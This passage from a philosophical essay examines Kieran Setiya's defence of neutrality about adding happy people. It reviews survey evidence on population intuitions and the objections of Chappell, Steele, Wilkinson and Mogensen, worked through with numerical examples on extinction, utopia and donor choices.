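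The researchers also asked 402 people to choose between happy civilisations of different sizes, all with enough resources and no overpopulation. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. This result is poor support for MacAskill's conclusion that we should try to make future civilisation big.

Small changes in wording also mattered. In a pilot study with 101 people, the same team described a magical machine that could create a person. Creating a happy person scored 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), while creating an unhappy person scored 1.4. This version would have looked like evidence for the procreation asymmetry if MacAskill had cited it.

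The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the study. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises it as original and highly relevant to policy. But according to a summary by Reinstein, Bruers has only "weak confidence" in its finding against neutrality, because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. The other, anonymous evaluator points out that participants had no experience of such choices and may have reported what they thought was socially appropriate. The evaluator also objects to treating an average of different moral views as what "people believe". An average of 4.74, for example, could come from a group in which half answered "equally good" and the rest averaged about 5.5.

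So these surveys count against the claim that neutrality is common sense, at least among Americans who take online surveys. They don't show that the total view is common sense either. Setiya appealed to common sense about how much weight to give tiny risks of extinction, which these experiments didn't test.

The surveys are even weaker evidence about whether neutrality is true. In the experiment with 482 people, participants also tended to prefer a population with 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 at −100, apparently because its average was higher. Few philosophers would conclude that adding a thousand people in near-maximal suffering is an improvement. Spears could reply that careful thought deserves more trust than first reactions, and reflection did move participants towards the total view when the populations were happy. But even after reflection, their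 average answer across the three comparisons of happy populations was 3.91, just short of the midpoint.

The surveys matter most when an argument rests only on an intuition. If many people don't find neutrality intuitive, Setiya can't persuade them by appealing to the intuition. He needs other reasons, such as those he might draw from his work on love and acquaintance. MacAskill's argument about his nephews and nieces has the same weakness, because it rests on what seems intuitive to him about children he already loves.

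## What population ethicists say the reply costs

Setiya's appeal to parity keeps neutrality consistent, but it commits him to claims about other outcomes, some of which are hard to believe. Chappell, Steele and the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson have each criticised him by name. Setiya doesn't seem to have answered them in print, so most of the replies below are ones he could give.

### Utopia and the barren rock

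Chappell complains that Setiya dismisses the total view because of the repugnant conclusion but never mentions the drawbacks of neutrality. If good lives don't make the world better, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock. Chappell finds this far more repugnant than the repugnant conclusion.

Setiya can answer that a rock lacks more than good lives, since he wants to preserve the human story rather than the number of people in it. Long Now Boston quotes the remark about the story without naming the speaker, but another quotation on the same page closely follows a sentence in Setiya's review, so both are almost certainly his.

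This helps with extinction, because a story is already under way, but not with comparing a universe in which nobody ever lives to one that contains a utopia, since the empty universe has no story to continue. Setiya could accept that these two are on a par, or say that excellent achievements make a world better in their own right. But someone who values excellence will probably want more excellent lives, so the number of such lives would matter again.

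It is also unclear what reasons an unfinished story gives us. Jonathan Knutzen argues that further cultural development would make human history more "collectively meaningful", and that extinction would be bad because it would rule this out. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if collective meaning resembles the meaning of an individual life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives.

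Chappell's next objection is that neutrality doesn't solve the problem that led Setiya to reject the total view, because it implies only that utopia is on a par with the repugnant world, not that it is better. The scoring method used earlier confirms this for a utopia of 10 billion people at level 90 and a repugnant world of 1,000 billion at level 1. At a critical level of 0, the repugnant world scores higher, with 1,000 billion to utopia's 900 billion. At a critical level of 5, utopia scores higher, with 850 billion to the repugnant world's minus 4,000 billion. If both critical levels are permissible, neither world is better.

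Setiya can avoid this result by starting the neutral range higher. If the lowest permissible critical level is 2, utopia scores higher at every permissible level. His phrase "good enough" is compatible with this change, but adding a person at level 1 would then make the world worse even though her life is worth living. A vast population at level 3 would still be on a par with utopia. Chappell points out that someone sympathetic to the total view can get the same results from a limited neutral range, where adding excellent lives above the range improves the world. The repugnant conclusion therefore gives Setiya no reason to prefer a range without an upper limit.

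Chappell also considers neutrality within a single life. If extra happy years were on a par with no extra years, an early death would be harmless. But neutrality about adding people doesn't imply neutrality about adding time to their lives, because someone who dies young loses something, whereas nobody loses anything when a child is never conceived.

Chappell has a second use for the comparison, however. A life made up of a huge number of barely pleasant moments could contain more total well-being than a century in utopia, yet the century seems better. Neutrality can't explain why, so we need another explanation, which Chappell suggests might apply to populations too. If it does, Setiya can't defend neutrality just by pointing to the repugnant conclusion.

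### How neutral additions cancel gains and losses

Steele's criticism starts from greedy neutrality, the problem that led Broome to give up neutrality. Steele presented it in a talk a month after Setiya's review appeared, and later developed it in a chapter for the volume that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad edited as *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Her example, which comes from Rabinowicz, uses four worlds:

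| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | – |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | – |

E is D with a third person added, and F is G with a third person added. If levels 1 and 3 are in the neutral range, D is on a par with E, and G is on a par with F. F also seems better than E, because the same three people have more well-being in total and share it equally.

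If F were worse than D, then D would be better than E by transitivity, since F is better than E. But D and E are on a par, so F can't be worse than D. This is surprising because F differs from D only in that the second person loses a unit, which is bad, and a third person comes into existence, which is supposed to be neutral.

Gains can disappear in the same way. If E were better than G, F would also be better than G, since F is better than E. But F and G are on a par. So E can't be better than G, even though the second person gains a unit and the new person has a life worth living.

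The losses can be much larger. Adding 1,000 people at level 1 to a world of ten people at level 90 produces a world on a par with the original. Lowering the original ten to level 10 and raising the 1,000 to level 3 then seems to be an improvement, because total well-being rises from 1,900 to 3,100 and the distribution becomes more equal. The final world is therefore no worse than the first, although each of the original ten has lost 80 units.

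Greedy neutrality helps Setiya in one respect. Chappell claims that if neutrality is true, a good enough party for the people already alive could more than make up for the extinction of everyone who would have come later. The world with the party is like D, where an existing person gains a unit of well-being and nobody comes later. The world without it is like F. Greedy neutrality implies that F is no worse than D, so the party doesn't more than make up for the missing future. Setiya still has to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the two worlds are on a par as far as well-being is concerned.

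Greedy neutrality also helps against the charge that the procreation asymmetry favours having no more children because some would be miserable. Mogensen (2023) answers this charge with an example in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Suppose there is one person at level 5. Adding two people at level 1 is neutral. But adding one at −1 and one at 5 is better than adding two at 1, because one person gains much more than the other loses. So adding the mixed pair can't be worse than adding nobody.

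### Can Setiya keep his ranking?

Setiya ranks world peace first, then the death of 99 percent of humanity, then extinction. Steele grants that neutrality removes the enormous gap in value between the last two, since it makes them plausibly incommensurable. But she thinks it makes peace and extinction incommensurable too.

To put her point in numbers, suppose one person represents everyone alive today and 1,000 people represent everyone who could come later.

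| Outcome | Present person | 1,000 future people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40 | – |
| Peace | 80 | 80 each |
| Early death, better future | 40 | 81 each |

If 81 is within the neutral range, the third outcome is on a par with extinction, because it differs only by the added lives. The third outcome also contains more well-being than peace, 81,040 units against 80,080. If this makes it better than peace, then peace can't be better than extinction, because otherwise the third outcome would be too. This follows even though peace doubles the present person's well-being and gives everyone else an excellent life. Steele suggests that implications of this kind are the most disturbing thing about neutrality.

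The same argument could also undermine Setiya's ranking of peace above a catastrophe followed by recovery. If peace would lead to many more people in total, the argument implies that it is no better than the catastrophe.

Setiya could deny that the third outcome is better than peace. A thousand people each gain one unit, but the present person loses 40, and Setiya has doubts about settling such conflicts by the number of people on each side. This reply fails if we raise the future people's welfare to 130. Each of them then gains more than the present person loses, and if the neutral range has no upper limit, the rest of the argument still works.

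Setiya could also put an upper limit on the neutral range. If it stops at 80, the third outcome is no longer on a par with extinction, and peace is better than extinction, as he wants. But then any future life above 80 makes the world better, and trillions of such lives would restore MacAskill's conclusion.

One could argue that peace is better because everyone alive today would be better off and everyone else would have a good life. Anyone who accepts this principle, and agrees that F is better than E, has to give up either neutrality or transitivity. The principle also makes E better than G, so by transitivity F is better than G. But F differs from G only by adding a person, which is supposed to be neutral.

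### Does the human story restore the ranking?

The continuation of the human story seems to be what Setiya needs, because it gives peace an advantage that doesn't depend on how many people there will be. Mogensen's problem for this kind of proposal is that if adding good lives can cancel gains to existing people, it may also cancel other values that favour survival.

In the example above, suppose that every critical level from 0 to 100 is permissible. At level 100, the 1,000 future people lower the score of peace by 20,000 units, and the present person's gain offsets only 40 of them. Peace is better than extinction at every permissible level only if the human story is worth more than 19,960 units, about 500 times what the present person gains. With 2,000 future people, the story would have to be worth about twice as much. So the more people there are to carry the story on, the more it must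 be worth for survival to be better. If there is no highest permissible level, no finite value for the story is enough.

Setiya's way out is to deny that the story is one more good to add to the total. We might have a reason to carry on what earlier generations began, as we have a reason to keep a promise, whether or not the resulting world is better. This fits his remark that we have "unfinished business", but it no longer amounts to the ranking, on which peace is better than extinction. Mogensen considers a related view, that humanity is something valuable that already exists and that we should conserve, and thinks it supports survival less than its defenders claim. Even so, in an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

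### What this means for a donor

Steele also thinks that neutrality doesn't protect present people from the demands of future ones. On the total view, enough future lives outweigh any loss to people alive today, and under neutrality, as Steele puts it, they can still offset that loss.

In the earlier choice between saving a million people and reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million, the reduction saves 8,000 present people in expectation and adds 8 million future ones. The critical level can be anywhere from 0 to 100. If each present person saved gains 40 units and the future people live at level 80, reducing the risk is better by about 600 million units at a critical level of 0, but saving the million is better by about 200 million at a critical level of 100. Because the ranking changes within the range, neither option is better.

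Setiya can still deny that we must let the million people die, the conclusion he most wanted to avoid. But he can't say on these grounds that saving them is the better choice, or criticise a donor who prefers to reduce the risk. Parity alone doesn't support his claim that we should care about the people who will exist and "not about the number of good lives there will be".

Broome thinks the problem extends to climate change. He says global warming will probably change the size of the population a great deal, so if such changes are neutral, we would have to conclude that warming is "probably not bad, but neutral". Steele answers that neutrality is less greedy if we rank populations of the same size by their total well-being, whoever belongs to them. For example, let the neutral range run from 20 to 70, and compare 1,000 people at level 60 in a cooler world with 1,010 different people at level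 40 in a warmer one. The cooler world scores at least 19,800 units more at every level in that range, so the ten extra people can't cancel the loss. Setiya can then say that warming is bad if it changes people's lives much more than it changes their number. Extinction is the hardest case for him because nearly everything at stake is a difference in the number of people.

### When the number of people is fixed

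Neutrality does not apply to threats that leave the number of people unchanged. Steele notes in her chapter that Setiya lists one such threat, value lock-in, alongside threats to survival.

Wilkinson (2023) makes such cases central in *How to neglect the long term*. He lists Setiya among the critics who think longtermism fails for moral reasons, however large the future is and however easily we could improve it. He says Setiya explicitly appeals to the idea that favouring the present can be "better for some and worse for no one". Because of the non-identity problem, the people who live in a neglected future can't complain that we made them worse off.

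Wilkinson's smallest example has one present person, whom we can call Pat, and two future people. The future people will be Ann and Ben if we favour the present, and Cal and Dee if we favour the future. An "okay" life is still worth living.

| Outcome | Pat | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | great | okay | okay | – | – |
| Better future | okay | – | – | great | great |
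| Rearranged | great | great | okay | – | – |

Three principles together imply that the better future is the better outcome:

1. **Anonymity.** Only the levels of well-being matter, not who has them. "Better future" and "Rearranged" each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good.
2. **Same-Person Pareto.** If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some of them and worse for none, it is better. "Rearranged" is better for Ann than "Better present" and the same for Pat and Ben, so it is better.
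3. **Transitivity.** "Better future" is as good as "Rearranged", which is better than "Better present". So "Better future" is better than "Better present".

The "worse for no one" test faces a problem even without Anonymity, which a critic might reject because it treats present and future people as interchangeable. Consider a fourth outcome, in which Ann has a great life, while Cal and a new person, Eve, have okay lives. "Better present" is better than "Better future" for Pat, the only person in both. "Better future" is better than the fourth outcome for Cal, the only person in both. And the fourth outcome is better than "Better present" for Ann. If an outcome were better whenever it was better for some and worse for no one, these three would form a circle, each better than the next.

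Wilkinson uses the same outcomes to prove a more general result that doesn't assume Anonymity. Anyone who denies that improving the future can ever be better must give up Same-Person Pareto, transitivity, or the principle that outcomes with equal numbers of people are always comparable.

Setiya probably doesn't hold the view under attack. In his parity reply, he already ranks having the child without migraines above having the other, although having the other would be worse for no one. He therefore can't accept the "worse for no one" test in general, and any remarks of his that rely on it conflict with his reply. In the sentence Wilkinson quotes, Setiya attributes to longtermists the claim that it is "always better, other things equal, if another person exists". That claim is about how many people there are, so he can reject it while agreeing that "Better future" is the better outcome.

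But accepting this creates a problem when the number of future people is fixed. Suppose that 8 trillion people will live whatever we do, and that a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of raising each of their lives by 40 units. The expected gain is 320 million units. Saving a million people who would each gain 40 units is worth 40 million. The long-term option is again worth eight times as much, but this time it adds no people, so neutrality can't reduce the expected gain.

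Setiya could refuse to base the choice on such small probabilities. Wilkinson replies by imagining a policy that is certain to produce the better future. We exchange it for one that is slightly less likely to succeed but would make future lives far better, and repeat this until the chance of success is one in a thousand. If every exchange is an improvement, the last policy is better than the first. To block the argument without giving up transitivity, Setiya must say that at some point even an enormous gain doesn't justify a tiny increase in risk. Wilkinson calls this "Timidity" and finds it absurd, though some people may find it more acceptable than letting a million people die.

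Wilkinson then extends his results to policies that also make the future population larger. This often requires a further principle, Benign Excellent Addition: if a change would be an improvement without a certain extra person, the change together with that person is at least as good as no change, provided her life is excellent. Wilkinson calls this uncontroversial, but defenders of greedy neutrality have to reject it if the neutral range includes excellent lives. They can say only that the change and the extra person together don't make things worse. So Wilkinson's argument against neglecting extinction doesn't refute Setiya, although it adds another principle to those he has to deny.

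### Other defenders of neutrality

Setiya isn't the only philosopher who would accept this consequence. Broome finds it compelling that a bad change and a neutral one must add up to a bad one. Johann Frick calls this the decomposition principle. According to Mogensen, many who responded to Broome, including Rabinowicz, Frick and Nebel, think it reasonable to give up this principle instead.

Rabinowicz defends neutrality by explaining it in terms of the preferences that people may permissibly have. Steele reads him as holding a moderate version, close to the total view but with a neutral range. Setiya needs a much wider range. Frick and Nebel start from conditional reasons, like those behind Wolfendale's duty to a child one decides to have. Their approach is closer to Setiya's own remarks about caring for those who will exist.

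In 2022 Frick also proposed that which of two outcomes is better can depend on the other options available. This might help Setiya with his ranking, because a choice between peace and extinction would not include the third outcome that caused the problem. Mogensen objects that the outcomes might not result from anyone's choice. A natural disaster could bring them about, and it is hard to see why their value should then be different.

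Unlike all of them, Roberts keeps exact equality and restricts when it applies. *Modal Ethics Part II Narrow Neutrality* (2016) distinguishes a person's welfare (how good her existence is for her) from her "personal good" (how good her existence is for the world). A life can then be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. Setiya needs this distinction too, though he combines it with parity.
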